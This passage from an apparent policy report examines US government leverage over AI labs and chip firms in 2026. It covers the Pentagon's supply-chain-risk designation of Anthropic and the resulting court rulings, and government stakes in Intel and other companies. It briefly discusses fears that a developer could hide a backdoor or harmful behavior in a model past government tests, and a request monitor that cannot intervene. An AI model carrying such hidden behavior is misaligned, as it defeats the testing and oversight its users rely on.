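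Genesis itself provides the best evidence on this question. In the summer of 2026, the department announced Genesis-Science-1, a model that a private company, Arcee AI, is making to help scientists with tasks such as updating old software and analyzing experiments. According to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026), the company secures the computing power, prepares the training data and trains the model, while the national laboratories supply scientific material, design tests and judge the results.

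This arrangement suggests that the department could not easily train such a model itself. Arcee's largest earlier model has 400 billion parameters, and the company is much smaller than the leading labs. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) reported that the department also chose Reflection AI to supply models to the national laboratories. In both military and scientific work, the government supplied data and problems, and private companies built the models.

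As of early December 2026, the government probably could not train a model to match the best private ones. Solstice could supply the hardware for one large run, but the government would still need several hundred people who know how to do the rest of the work, and they work for the labs. It might hire some of them for a well-funded national effort, but nothing in the Genesis budget so far looks like an attempt to do so.

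### Models the government can keep

Genesis-Science-1 will be an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights. Argonne National Laboratory's *About Genesis-Science-1* explains that the laboratories may need to run a model on their own computers, adapt it to a specialized field, and preserve one version for years. A scientist cannot exactly repeat an old analysis if the company that supplied the model has since replaced it.

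Reflection also makes open-weight models. Once the government has a copy of an open model, it can keep using it, whereas it can lose a closed one if the lab raises its prices, shuts down or objects to a project. This practical argument is better than Reflection's claim that scientific discovery is impossible with a closed model, which is plainly too strong, since OpenAI and Anthropic contribute closed models to the same program.

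Open weights can therefore make the government independent of the labs without giving it any control over them. A department that could meet most of its needs with a downloaded model would have less reason to force a lab to hand over its weights or change its terms. But the best closed models are usually ahead, and a lead of a few months could matter a great deal for hacking or intelligence work. Officials would still want access to those models, and perhaps a way to make sure nobody could withdraw it.

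### Federal land for data centers

The government also has land, and AI companies are struggling to find enough sites with a good supply of power. In January 2025, President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments to find federal sites that private companies could lease for AI data centers. Trump replaced that order in July 2025 with one intended to speed up permits, but kept the idea of using federal sites. The Energy Department then chose four: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge reservation, a former uranium plant in Paducah, Kentucky, and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. In October 2025, the Air Force offered about 3,100 acres on five bases.

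As a landlord, the government has much less control over a data center than it would as the data center's owner. Under these plans, companies pay for the buildings and chips, and the government gets rent or some other benefit. Suppose the cloud company that serves Tallis, the hypothetical lab from earlier, builds a data center at Paducah. Owning the land would not by itself allow the government to enter the building and run Tallis's third model.

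The lease could still give officials a say they would not have in Texas. Before the cloud company signs, the government can ask for security inspections, limits on foreign staff, or a reserved share of the computing power. The company might accept because it badly wants the power connection. Once it has spent $20 billion on the site, it cannot move, and it could be wary of quarreling with the government because it will need later permits and extensions. The government would then have real leverage over the cloud company, which owns the machines, but would affect Tallis only indirectly.

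### Cheap control later, or a dependent state

The purchases support two different accounts of where the relationship is heading. In the first, they make later government control easier. Suppose a developer, Tallis, takes a small military contract. It hires cleared staff, installs a model on a classified network and names a team to adjust the model's filters when the department asks. After three years, officials know which engineers matter and how to run the model on their own systems. If they want more authority over Tallis in a crisis, they can start with a working arrangement and people they already trust.

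The contracts would also weaken Tallis's legal defenses. Tallis could no longer refuse a priority-rated order by arguing that it does not supply models for classified use, and officials could classify whatever it produced under a secret contract. A company that never worked with the government would avoid both problems.

In the second account, the government buys models because it cannot make them. It has paid little, accepted gifts from its suppliers, and asked a small company to train its flagship scientific model. If one lab stopped supplying the government, officials could switch to a competitor, but they could not replace the whole industry. On this view, the labs are more like the makers of ordinary office software, because agencies depend heavily on their products but do not control the companies.

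The evidence up to December 2026 fits the second account better. The sums are too small to make most labs dependent on them, and the government's known rights mostly cover its own copies and uses. The strongest evidence for the first account is Google's reported promise to adjust its filters, along with the clearances and classified installations. These could quickly become important if officials had a legal order or a large budget behind them, but alone they give the department little power over a lab's other work.

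The two accounts predict different behavior when the department asks for something outside a contract, such as a delay in releasing a commercial model or a change to how the lab trains the next one. If Tallis agreed because it feared losing its federal business, that would show that the department's purchases had given it control over the lab. If Tallis refused and the department bought from a competitor instead, the department would still be only a customer. The result would be harder to interpret if officials had also threatened Tallis with an export order or other legal action, because nobody outside the negotiations could tell which threat had worked.

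## The 2026 attempt to make Anthropic change its terms

The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 is the closest thing yet to a real test of whether a lab gives in to government pressure. The department wanted Anthropic to drop two limits on how the military could use its model, Claude. When Anthropic refused, officials made two threats and carried out one. Anthropic kept its limits and sued in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions.

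### The clause and the two limits

On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts include "any lawful use" language. The instruction appeared in a strategy memo under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", as Judge Rita Lin recounts in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Anthropic had faced the same demand since the fall of 2025, when the two sides began discussing putting Claude on the GenAI.mil service. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's terms for them were already looser than its ordinary ones, allowing offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, for example. During the talks, Anthropic agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions, but it would not drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous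 warfare, in which weapons choose and attack people without a human decision.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supported the weapons ban because he thought Claude could not yet run autonomous weapons reliably, and a mistake could kill the wrong people. He supported the surveillance ban because he thought lawmakers had not foreseen what AI makes possible when they wrote the existing rules. For instance, an agency may lawfully buy a person's location records and read their public posts, but until recently no agency had the staff to do this for millions of people. A promise to obey the law would therefore not have satisfied Anthropic.

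The limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see or block the department's requests to Claude, so it might never have found out if a commander had ignored the terms. The version for national security users included a monitor that scored requests for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores, and the monitor could not interrupt anything.

### A Friday deadline

From December to early March, Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering. The emails stayed polite, unlike the public argument. In January, Amodei published a long essay in which he called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies. Hegseth said the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars".

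The two men met on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every other agency, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits, though the act may not allow that.

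Amodei publicly refused on February 26, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Defense Department and others six months to phase it out. He wrote that Anthropic would face "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during that period.

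A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also barred every contractor, supplier or partner of the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The ban was much more dangerous to the company than losing federal customers because, read literally, it would have stopped Amazon and Google, which both sell to the military, from renting Anthropic the computers that run Claude.

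Neither post mentioned the Defense Production Act, and the department did not use it. OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work that night. Amodei told his staff in a memo, which soon leaked, that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater".

Civilian agencies obeyed Trump quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, a State Department official told colleagues to cancel everything with Anthropic, and the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders. But negotiations continued. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

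### What worried the department

Michael argued for the designation in a four-page memo dated March 2. He described an AI model as a "black box" in which a hostile company could hide biases or a back door, and he feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a war. He wrote that the risk grew when Anthropic insisted on limits beyond those in the law, and again when it asked for an "approval role" in operations. He later explained that the "approval role" referred to a December 4 meeting, at which Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a limit.

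Having to call Anthropic during combat could be a serious problem. Suppose dozens of small attack boats approach a warship, and the captain wants software built on Claude to choose and hit targets faster than a person could. The department's lawyers think this is lawful, but the contract forbids it. The captain would then have to break the contract, reach someone at Anthropic or fight without the software.

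Michael also cited a January incident in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor, reportedly Palantir, about the use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports identified the operation as the January 3 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic called this a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

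Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, makes the general argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), a statement on the California ruling. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he argues that a supplier of something mission-critical creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses.

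That is a good reason to buy a different model, and nobody disputed the department's right to do so. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. It was less clear whether Anthropic's position also made the company a security threat. The government argued that ordinary purchasing decisions were not enough, because Claude could still reach military systems inside a contractor's product. Lin found no mention of this concern in Michael's memo, and she noted that procurement rules already restrict the use of barred subcontractors.

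Anthropic cannot reach, change or switch off Claude once it is running on a department system, so the fear of a remote shutdown turned out to be unfounded. In a sworn statement on March 17, Michael said interference before or during an operation was reasonably likely. A week later he discussed only the risk from new versions.

That remaining risk is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic trains each new version and a developer that wanted to hide a harmful behavior might get it past the department's tests. But the same is true of every lab, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. In the government's view, Anthropic differed from other labs because the department no longer trusted it.

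### Two laws on supply-chain risk

Hegseth used two laws at once. Both let an official exclude a supplier from certain government purchases without the usual hearing for barring a contractor. Both also require a written finding that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The annual defense act for 2011 | A 2018 law on supply-chain security |
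| Who can use it | The Defense Department | The head of any federal agency |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Type of risk | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, theft of data or other manipulation |
| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology more generally |
| Steps before a decision | Consultation, a risk assessment by the intelligence under secretary, notice to Congress | A joint recommendation by senior officials, notice to Congress, and notice to the company with 30 days to reply, unless the matter is urgent |
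| Where a company can sue | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington |

Congress wrote the older law because it was concerned about foreign-made components and counterfeit code. The department's 2012 instructions describe the danger as sabotage by foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, calls the law's use against Anthropic unprecedented.

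Neither law lets the defense secretary forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with a company. The government admitted this in court and did not defend that part of Hegseth's post, although he never withdrew it.

### The case in California

Anthropic sued on March 9 in San Francisco over the older law and the two social media posts, and in Washington over the newer law. Judge Lin's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, issued on March 26 in the Northern District of California, suspended Trump's ban, Hegseth's boycott and the designation under section 3252. On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all of its claims.

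Anthropic argued first that the designation was arbitrary and went beyond the statute. The government replied that the department has expertise in predicting supply-chain risks and that judges should defer to it. Lin held that section 3252 concerns covert acts, while Anthropic had stated its limits openly. The department had also taken procedural shortcuts. Its letters to Congress did not discuss any less intrusive measures. Its rules assign the risk assessment to the intelligence under secretary, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. He finished his memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

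Anthropic's second claim was that the government had retaliated against it for its public speech and for petitioning officials, both of which the First Amendment protects. The government answered that this was a contract dispute, that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly, and that it had kept negotiating after Amodei's public statements. But Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons for its conclusion, and the department had accepted the same limits for two years while granting the company a top-secret clearance. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of a critic. She did not need to decide the petition claim.

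Anthropic also argued that the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process gave it a right to be heard first. The government said the chance to ask for reconsideration afterward was enough. Lin disagreed because the matter was not urgent, and because Anthropic could have corrected the mistake about remote shutdowns immediately if anyone had asked.

Anthropic lost its argument, based on the steel seizure case, that no statute or constitutional power allowed Trump to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin held that the company had not shown this. The holding matters for other labs because it may leave a president wide freedom to tell agencies what not to buy, as long as the order does not punish speech or deny a company due process.

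Lin set aside the designation and the boycott and approved a permanent injunction against the agencies. Her ruling does not require the department to buy or keep using Claude. On April 2, the government had appealed her March order to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the court in Washington ruled.

### The case in Washington

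The D.C. Circuit was much more sympathetic to the department. On April 8, three judges refused to suspend the designation under section 4713. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the department gets AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that at the May 19 hearing, two of the judges doubted whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all.

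The same two judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, ruled for the department on September 25 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Trump appointed both. Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, and Karen Henderson, whom the first President Bush appointed, dissented.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the majority's reasoning. The newer law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function, and the majority held that this definition depends on Anthropic's conduct and requires no bad motive. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have no remote switch, but answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the military cannot keep using old versions forever.

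The majority also rejected Anthropic's other claims. It found that the department had excluded Claude because the company refused a contract term, regardless of what the company had said about AI safety. It also found that the lack of advance notice had done no harm, because the department sent its reasons on March 19, Anthropic replied, and Hegseth denied its request for reconsideration on June 3. The majority added that the need to act quickly justified hearing from the company afterward, which is unconvincing because the department had given itself 180 days to remove Claude.

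Henderson read "manipulate" alongside nearby words such as "sabotage" and took it to mean deliberate, deceptive interference. She wrote that Congress had not aimed the law at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its terms. Her reading fits the list of verbs better, but the majority can point out that Congress left the word "adversary" out of the 2018 law. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress had described the threats it meant.

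| Court | Date | Judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern District of California | March 26 | One | Suspends the section 3252 designation, the boycott and Trump's ban |
| D.C. Circuit | April 8 | Three, in an unsigned order | Leaves the section 4713 designation in force during the case |
| Northern District of California | August 27 | One | Sets aside the section 3252 designation and the boycott; approves an injunction against carrying out Trump's ban |
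| D.C. Circuit | September 25 | 2–1 | Upholds the section 4713 designation |

The two courts can both be right about the statutes, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older one. They disagree more directly about why the government acted, although they were judging different actions. Lin reviewed a boycott, a government-wide ban and two angry posts, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed one department's decision about its own suppliers. If Anthropic had refused the clause in private, the department would quite likely have dropped Claude anyway, but it is hard to imagine the president banning the company from every agency.

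In practice, the department may keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work on those systems. Civilian agencies may still use Claude, and defense contractors may do other business with Anthropic.

On October 13, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also argues that the ruling conflicts with the court's earlier decisions. An August ruling may support that argument, since a D.C. Circuit panel held that the department should have heard from Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker, before labeling it a Chinese military company.

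The court had not decided on the petition by November 20. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) writes that a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but the split vote and the importance of the question also suggest that a rehearing is likely.

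### Calling a supplier dangerous and essential

On February 24, Hegseth threatened to treat Anthropic either as too risky to do business with or as so essential that the government had to compel it to cooperate. Lin took this as evidence that the department did not believe Anthropic was a threat.

The two positions can be consistent. A country that gets most of its gas through one foreign-owned pipeline may call the pipeline essential and its owner a risk, both because it depends on the pipeline. A military that relies on Claude might reasonably worry that Anthropic could withhold the next version or restrict its use. It could respond by forcing the company to supply it or by finding another supplier. Under the D.C. Circuit's broad definition of risk, an official could hold both views without accusing Anthropic of bad intentions.

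But the department also accused Anthropic of being a possible saboteur, which is very hard to reconcile with the threat to compel it. If officials believed that Anthropic's engineers might secretly poison a model, ordering those engineers to retrain one against their will would be extremely risky. The government later told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter its models regardless of what its contract said. If that had been the main worry in February, a signature would not have removed it, yet Hegseth was ready to drop the matter in return for one.

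The government's other behavior also suggests that officials added the sabotage theory because the older statute required it, though their worry about Anthropic's limits was probably sincere. Lin found no mention of a supply-chain concern in the record before the talks became public. According to press reports she cites, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began using Anthropic's Mythos model around April.

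### What the government got

The department did not get the change it wanted. Anthropic had given up most of its restrictions in ordinary bargaining before anyone threatened it, and it kept the last two despite the threats. The department instead replaced Claude. By September 10, it had moved 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). Vincent reported the next day that the rest would soon follow (2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The department's own 180-day deadline had passed about a week earlier, so replacing one model took more than half a year, even with several willing suppliers.

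It did get the clause from xAI, OpenAI and, reportedly, Google. Hegseth had said on February 24 that the other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns, which suggests that most of them needed little persuading, and they also stood to gain Anthropic's business. Lin thought the punishment was meant as an example to other companies. Google is the most likely to have agreed partly out of fear, because it did so after the designation, but it had commercial reasons to sign too.

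Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, as did several technology trade associations. One of these, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling has left contractors less certain of what might count as a supply-chain risk.

The ruling may be the most useful thing the government obtained. Unless the full court reverses it, a defense secretary would no longer need the doubtful parts of the Defense Production Act to pressure a military supplier. If the safeguards that OpenAI controls under its classified agreement blocked a lawful request, an official could argue, in the majority's terms, that OpenAI had manipulated the product to deny its function. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's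 demands or risk the same label.

### What it cost Anthropic

Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and similar customers, and reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers told it they were worried about the designation. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

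Anthropic nevertheless grew enormously in 2026, which the government cited as proof that the label had done little harm. Lin gave this argument almost no weight, because her injunction had blocked most of the measures after only 27 days.

The D.C. Circuit never suspended the designation under section 4713, so Anthropic's growth shows that a frontier lab can prosper while the Defense Department excludes it, but not that a lab could survive a boycott by every company that sells to the military, including those that rent out computers. Anthropic avoided such a boycott because it quickly won in court against a measure for which the government had no legal basis.

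Anthropic has also resumed working with other parts of the government. It briefed officials on Mythos before releasing it to partners and gave national security agencies free help with it. On April 17, about seven weeks after Trump promised never to do business with the company again, Amodei held talks at the White House that Anthropic called productive. By October, Anthropic was contributing to the Energy Department's Genesis Mission.

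### Whether the threats were enough

The threat to invoke the Defense Production Act did not give the government enough leverage over Anthropic. The company's lawyers had a good case against such an order, its federal contract was small, and the company believed that giving up the two limits would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had created it. James Baker argued that a power can provide enough leverage without being used, and this may still be true for a lab that cares less about the particular demand or depends more on military money.

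The June export controls were far more effective, bringing promises from Anthropic in less than three weeks. In February, the government could lawfully withdraw only its own business, a small part of Anthropic's revenue. The June controls took away a product that customers around the world were paying for, and no court intervened before Anthropic made its promises. Those promises were also much easier to make, since Anthropic kept both of the limits it had refused to drop.

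## Government shareholdings in chip firms and proposals for AI labs

Anthropic made promises in response to the June export controls, although the government owned no part of the company. In the chip industry, the government has become a shareholder but has gained little formal control. Since August 2025 it has acquired almost a tenth of Intel and agreed to take stakes in more than a dozen smaller firms, mostly without any right to direct their managers. As of early December 2026 it had no known stake in a frontier AI lab, although OpenAI, Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders had each proposed some form of government stake.

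### Intel's agreement with the Commerce Department

Intel was the largest beneficiary of the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes chip factories in the United States. In November 2024, the Commerce Department promised it up to $7.9 billion in grants for commercial factories. Intel also won an award under Secure Enclave, a program to make chips for military and intelligence agencies. By mid-2025, it had received only $2.2 billion of the factory money.

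On August 22, 2025, Intel agreed to issue shares in return for the rest. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a disclosure filed with the securities regulator three days later, gives the main terms:

- **Money:** The government pays $8.87 billion, made up of $5.7 billion in remaining factory grants and $3.17 billion for Secure Enclave.
- **Shares:** Intel issues 433.3 million new shares. More than a third of them sit in escrow until the Secure Enclave money arrives.
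- **Warrants:** The government may buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each, but only if Intel's holding in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51% within five years.
- **Votes:** The government votes as Intel's board recommends, with a few exceptions.
- **Resale:** The government may not sell for a year, and after that only through offerings spread among many investors.

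The new shares were equal to 9.9% of the company, at an average price of $20.47 each, according to Intel's announcement. The government got no board seat and no right to inside information, according to GovConWire. The shares carry votes, although Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said a few days before the announcement that they would not, according to Fortune (2025). The government has promised to cast most of its votes with the board, which makes it harder for other shareholders to remove Intel's managers.

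The government may vote freely on a breach of the agreement, or on a proposal that would seriously harm its relationship with Intel. An official could read the second exception broadly, but the government would still have less than a tenth of the votes.

### The conditions that Commerce gave up

Under the 2024 grant agreement, Intel earned each payment by reaching a milestone, and Commerce could withhold money if Intel did not finish a factory in time. The parties later removed the remaining milestones, a rule that gave Commerce part of any unusually high cash flow from each project, and most workforce requirements, according to Intel's August 29 filing, *Form 8-K* (2025). GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, explains that Intel's projects now count as complete once Intel has spent $7.865 billion on eligible costs. Intel certified when the deal closed that it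 had already spent that much.

Commerce therefore has less formal say over Intel's factories as a shareholder than it had as a grant-maker. Intel had announced a month before the deal that it was slowing construction in Ohio, and after the deal officials could no longer withhold grant money to speed it up. A September letter to Lutnick, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), complained that the money came with "no meaningful strings attached". That is only a slight exaggeration, as some restrictions survive, such as limits on expanding chip production in certain foreign countries and on spending the grants on dividends.

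The warrants are the main term that could still affect an important decision. Intel can still sell most of its foundry business, but doing so would let the government buy 240.5 million Intel shares at $20 each. At Intel's share price in early November 2026, about $55, that right would be worth roughly $8.5 billion, at the other shareholders' expense.

### How the board came to accept

The government had considerable influence over Intel before it owned any shares. On August 7, 2025, Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to Chinese companies. Tan visited the White House four days later, and Trump said afterward that Tan had "walked in wanting to keep his job".

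Citing court documents, Stan (2026), in *‘Rejection will have consequences’*, reports that in the following days a Commerce lawyer, David Shapiro, warned Intel's chief financial officer against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse but said he could not predict the consequences. He also advised Intel to consider how much the administration's support was worth, for instance in winning customers. Minutes of the directors' meeting describe the proposed terms as not yet "attractive to the company", but the directors approved the deal two days later.

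Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, sued the directors and the Commerce Department in March 2026. He argues in *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (Paisner, 2026) that the government extorted the shares and paid only with money Intel had already earned or was entitled to. Intel's lawyers reply that the board negotiated and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants.

Paisner's evidence of pressure is strong, but the claim that Intel got nothing is overstated. According to the complaint, Intel had submitted claims for only $850 million in earned but unpaid grants. Most of the other $4.8 billion depended on milestones that Intel might have missed because it was slowing construction. Getting that money at once and with fewer conditions had some value to Intel, though perhaps not as much as a tenth of the company.

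### The stake since 2025

The government has a large but unstable paper profit on the shares. *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026) values them at about $61 billion on June 22, 2026, when Intel's stock closed at a record, and about $24 billion on November 6, which is still well over twice the $8.9 billion in grants. Most of that profit depends on whether and when the government sells.

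In August 2026, Intel prepared its first sale of new stock since 1971. Tan called Lutnick before announcing it, according to Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel’s stock sale* (2026). Lutnick approved of the idea, and the government chose not to buy new shares, so its 9.9% holding was due to shrink. The sale grew from $15 billion to $20 billion.

The published terms did not require the call. A chief executive might consult any investor of that size, but few investors also control export licenses. The call suggests that a passive stake can give officials regular chances to influence a company informally. But Lutnick did not object, so the call is not evidence that Intel would have obeyed him if he had.

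The sale also tested a prediction by ITIF, a technology think tank. In August 2025, *The Trump Administration Should Refrain From Taking Equity in Semiconductor Companies* (2025) warned that issuing shares to the government would make it harder or more expensive for Intel to raise capital later. Intel evidently raised a great deal within a year, though the surge in its share price helped. ITIF's other objection has held up better. The grants were supposed to offset the higher cost of building chips in America, and taking shares in exchange for them takes back part of the subsidy.

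### Stakes in smaller companies

Commerce has since made shares a regular part of its chip subsidies. Under a funding notice revised in April 2026, applicants may have to provide equity, warrants, royalties or a share of revenue, according to NIST (2026), the Commerce agency that runs the program. The table draws on the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) and on GAO.

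| Recipient | Business | Federal money | What the government gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| xLight | Light sources for chipmaking machines | $150 million | Equity |
| USA Rare Earth | Metals and magnets | $277 million, plus a $1.3 billion loan | Equity worth $277 million, plus warrants |
| Nine firms, including IBM and GlobalFoundries | Quantum computing | About $2 billion | Equity, reportedly 1% of GlobalFoundries |
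| Seven firms, including GlobalFoundries and Kepler | Chip research | Up to $874 million | Minority stakes |

The last group had signed only letters of intent in July 2026, and TrendForce's *AI-Related Industries to Contribute More Than Half of Singapore’s Economic Growth* notes that Commerce still had to review the companies and could reduce the awards. The stakes will be non-controlling, like the one Commerce is taking in SandboxAQ, which uses AI to discover new materials (NIST (2026)). SandboxAQ is the most similar of these companies to an AI lab, but it does not compete with OpenAI or Anthropic to build general-purpose models.

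The Defense Department has its own program. In July 2025, it agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in the rare-earth miner MP Materials, which positioned it to become the company's largest shareholder. In 2026, it set up an Economic Defense Unit to make up to $200 billion in deals, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Administration’s Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground*, which counts about 30 deals across the administration. $200 billion would buy only about 11% of Anthropic at the higher estimate of Anthropic's November value.

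### A cut of chip sales to China

The government can also take part of a company's revenue without owning shares. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD reportedly agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold in China in return for export licenses. In December, Trump said Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%.

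The original arrangement has two legal problems. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and in 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a port charge on exports even though the government had called it a fee for services. The Export Control Reform Act also forbids fees for processing a license application. A company that cannot sell without paying has not volunteered to pay in any ordinary sense, though officials could argue that these companies did.

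In January 2026, the administration took a legally stronger route by imposing a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips entering the United States, with exemptions for American data centers and several other domestic uses. Chips made in Taiwan and bound for China had to pass through the United States for testing, so they would incur the tariff. The tariff relied on a 1962 trade law that the Supreme Court's ruling against emergency tariffs did not affect. An opponent could still argue that it is a disguised export tax, because it falls mainly on goods about to leave the country. Nvidia is unlikely to make that argument in court because it wants the sales.

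The revenue gives officials a financial reason to approve exports that their security advisers might oppose. It does not give them more power over Nvidia, because they could already refuse the company export licenses.

### The golden share in US Steel

Nippon Steel, a Japanese company, bought US Steel in June 2025. President Biden had blocked the purchase on national security grounds, but the Trump administration approved it on condition that the government receive a golden share. This share lets the president veto specified company decisions, such as moving the headquarters from Pittsburgh, sending production or jobs abroad, cutting promised investments, or closing certain plants early. It does not entitle the government to any of US Steel's profits.

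The administration reportedly used this power within three months. US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, but reversed its decision after Lutnick told the company that the president would not allow it. At about the same time, the government became a major shareholder in Intel but gave up the milestones that could have pushed Intel to finish its Ohio factory.

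The golden share also has a firmer legal basis than most of the Commerce Department's holdings, because Congress lets officials negotiate conditions for approving a foreign takeover. Officials could not use this power on an American-owned lab with no foreign buyer.

### Whether the government may buy shares

Congress has expressly allowed only a few agencies to invest in companies. They include the Small Business Administration and the International Development Finance Corporation, which invests abroad, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article by a former Pentagon official. For most of its recent deals, the administration has relied on laws that mention grants, loans and purchases but do not clearly mention shares.

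According to the Cato Institute, the Commerce Department's stakes appear to rest on the CHIPS Act, which lets the department make "other transactions" on terms the secretary considers appropriate and require payments as a condition of support. A government lawyer could call shares a form of payment. Cato objects that Congress did not clearly authorize Commerce to become a shareholder.

Cato has the better argument, partly because Congress has said so explicitly when it wanted an agency to invest. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly about tariffs in February 2026. But the CHIPS Act gives the secretary wide discretion over terms, and a judge might hesitate to cancel a deal that both sides have carried out. Intel warned investors that a court, Congress or a later administration could find all or part of its agreement "unauthorized, void or voidable".

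The Defense Department based its purchase of MP Materials stock on Section 303 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president "make provision" for purchases and subsidies. The Congressional Research Service notes that the section does not explicitly authorize equity investments.

Weak legal authority matters only if someone can challenge it in court, but taxpayers usually cannot sue over federal spending, and a company that has accepted the money seldom wants to. Paisner is suing on Intel's behalf, which requires showing that the directors could not fairly decide whether Intel itself should sue. The government moved the case from a Delaware state court to a federal court in April, as Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026) reported. A hearing is due on December 10. If the court dismisses the case because Paisner was the wrong person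 to bring it, the court will not decide whether the purchase was legal.

### Proposed limits in Congress

H.R. 7688, the House bill to renew the Defense Production Act, would set several limits on investments made under that act:

- The government could not acquire shares if that would give it 15% or more of a company.
- Officials would have to report that the company could not raise the money privately on commercially reasonable terms.
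- They would have to give Congress the documents within 10 days and sell the shares as soon as commercially feasible.
- Companies at least 20% owned by the president, the vice president, certain senior officials or their close relatives could not receive the act's financial incentives.

Reason's *Trump Keeps Taking Equity Shares of Private Companies* (2026) argues that the bill's limits on size, private funding and resale are not meaningful, and objects that the bill would codify the practice. Rules on how officials may buy shares do imply that they may buy them, so the bill would give future administrations a clearer power than Section 303 gives them now, in exchange for modest limits.

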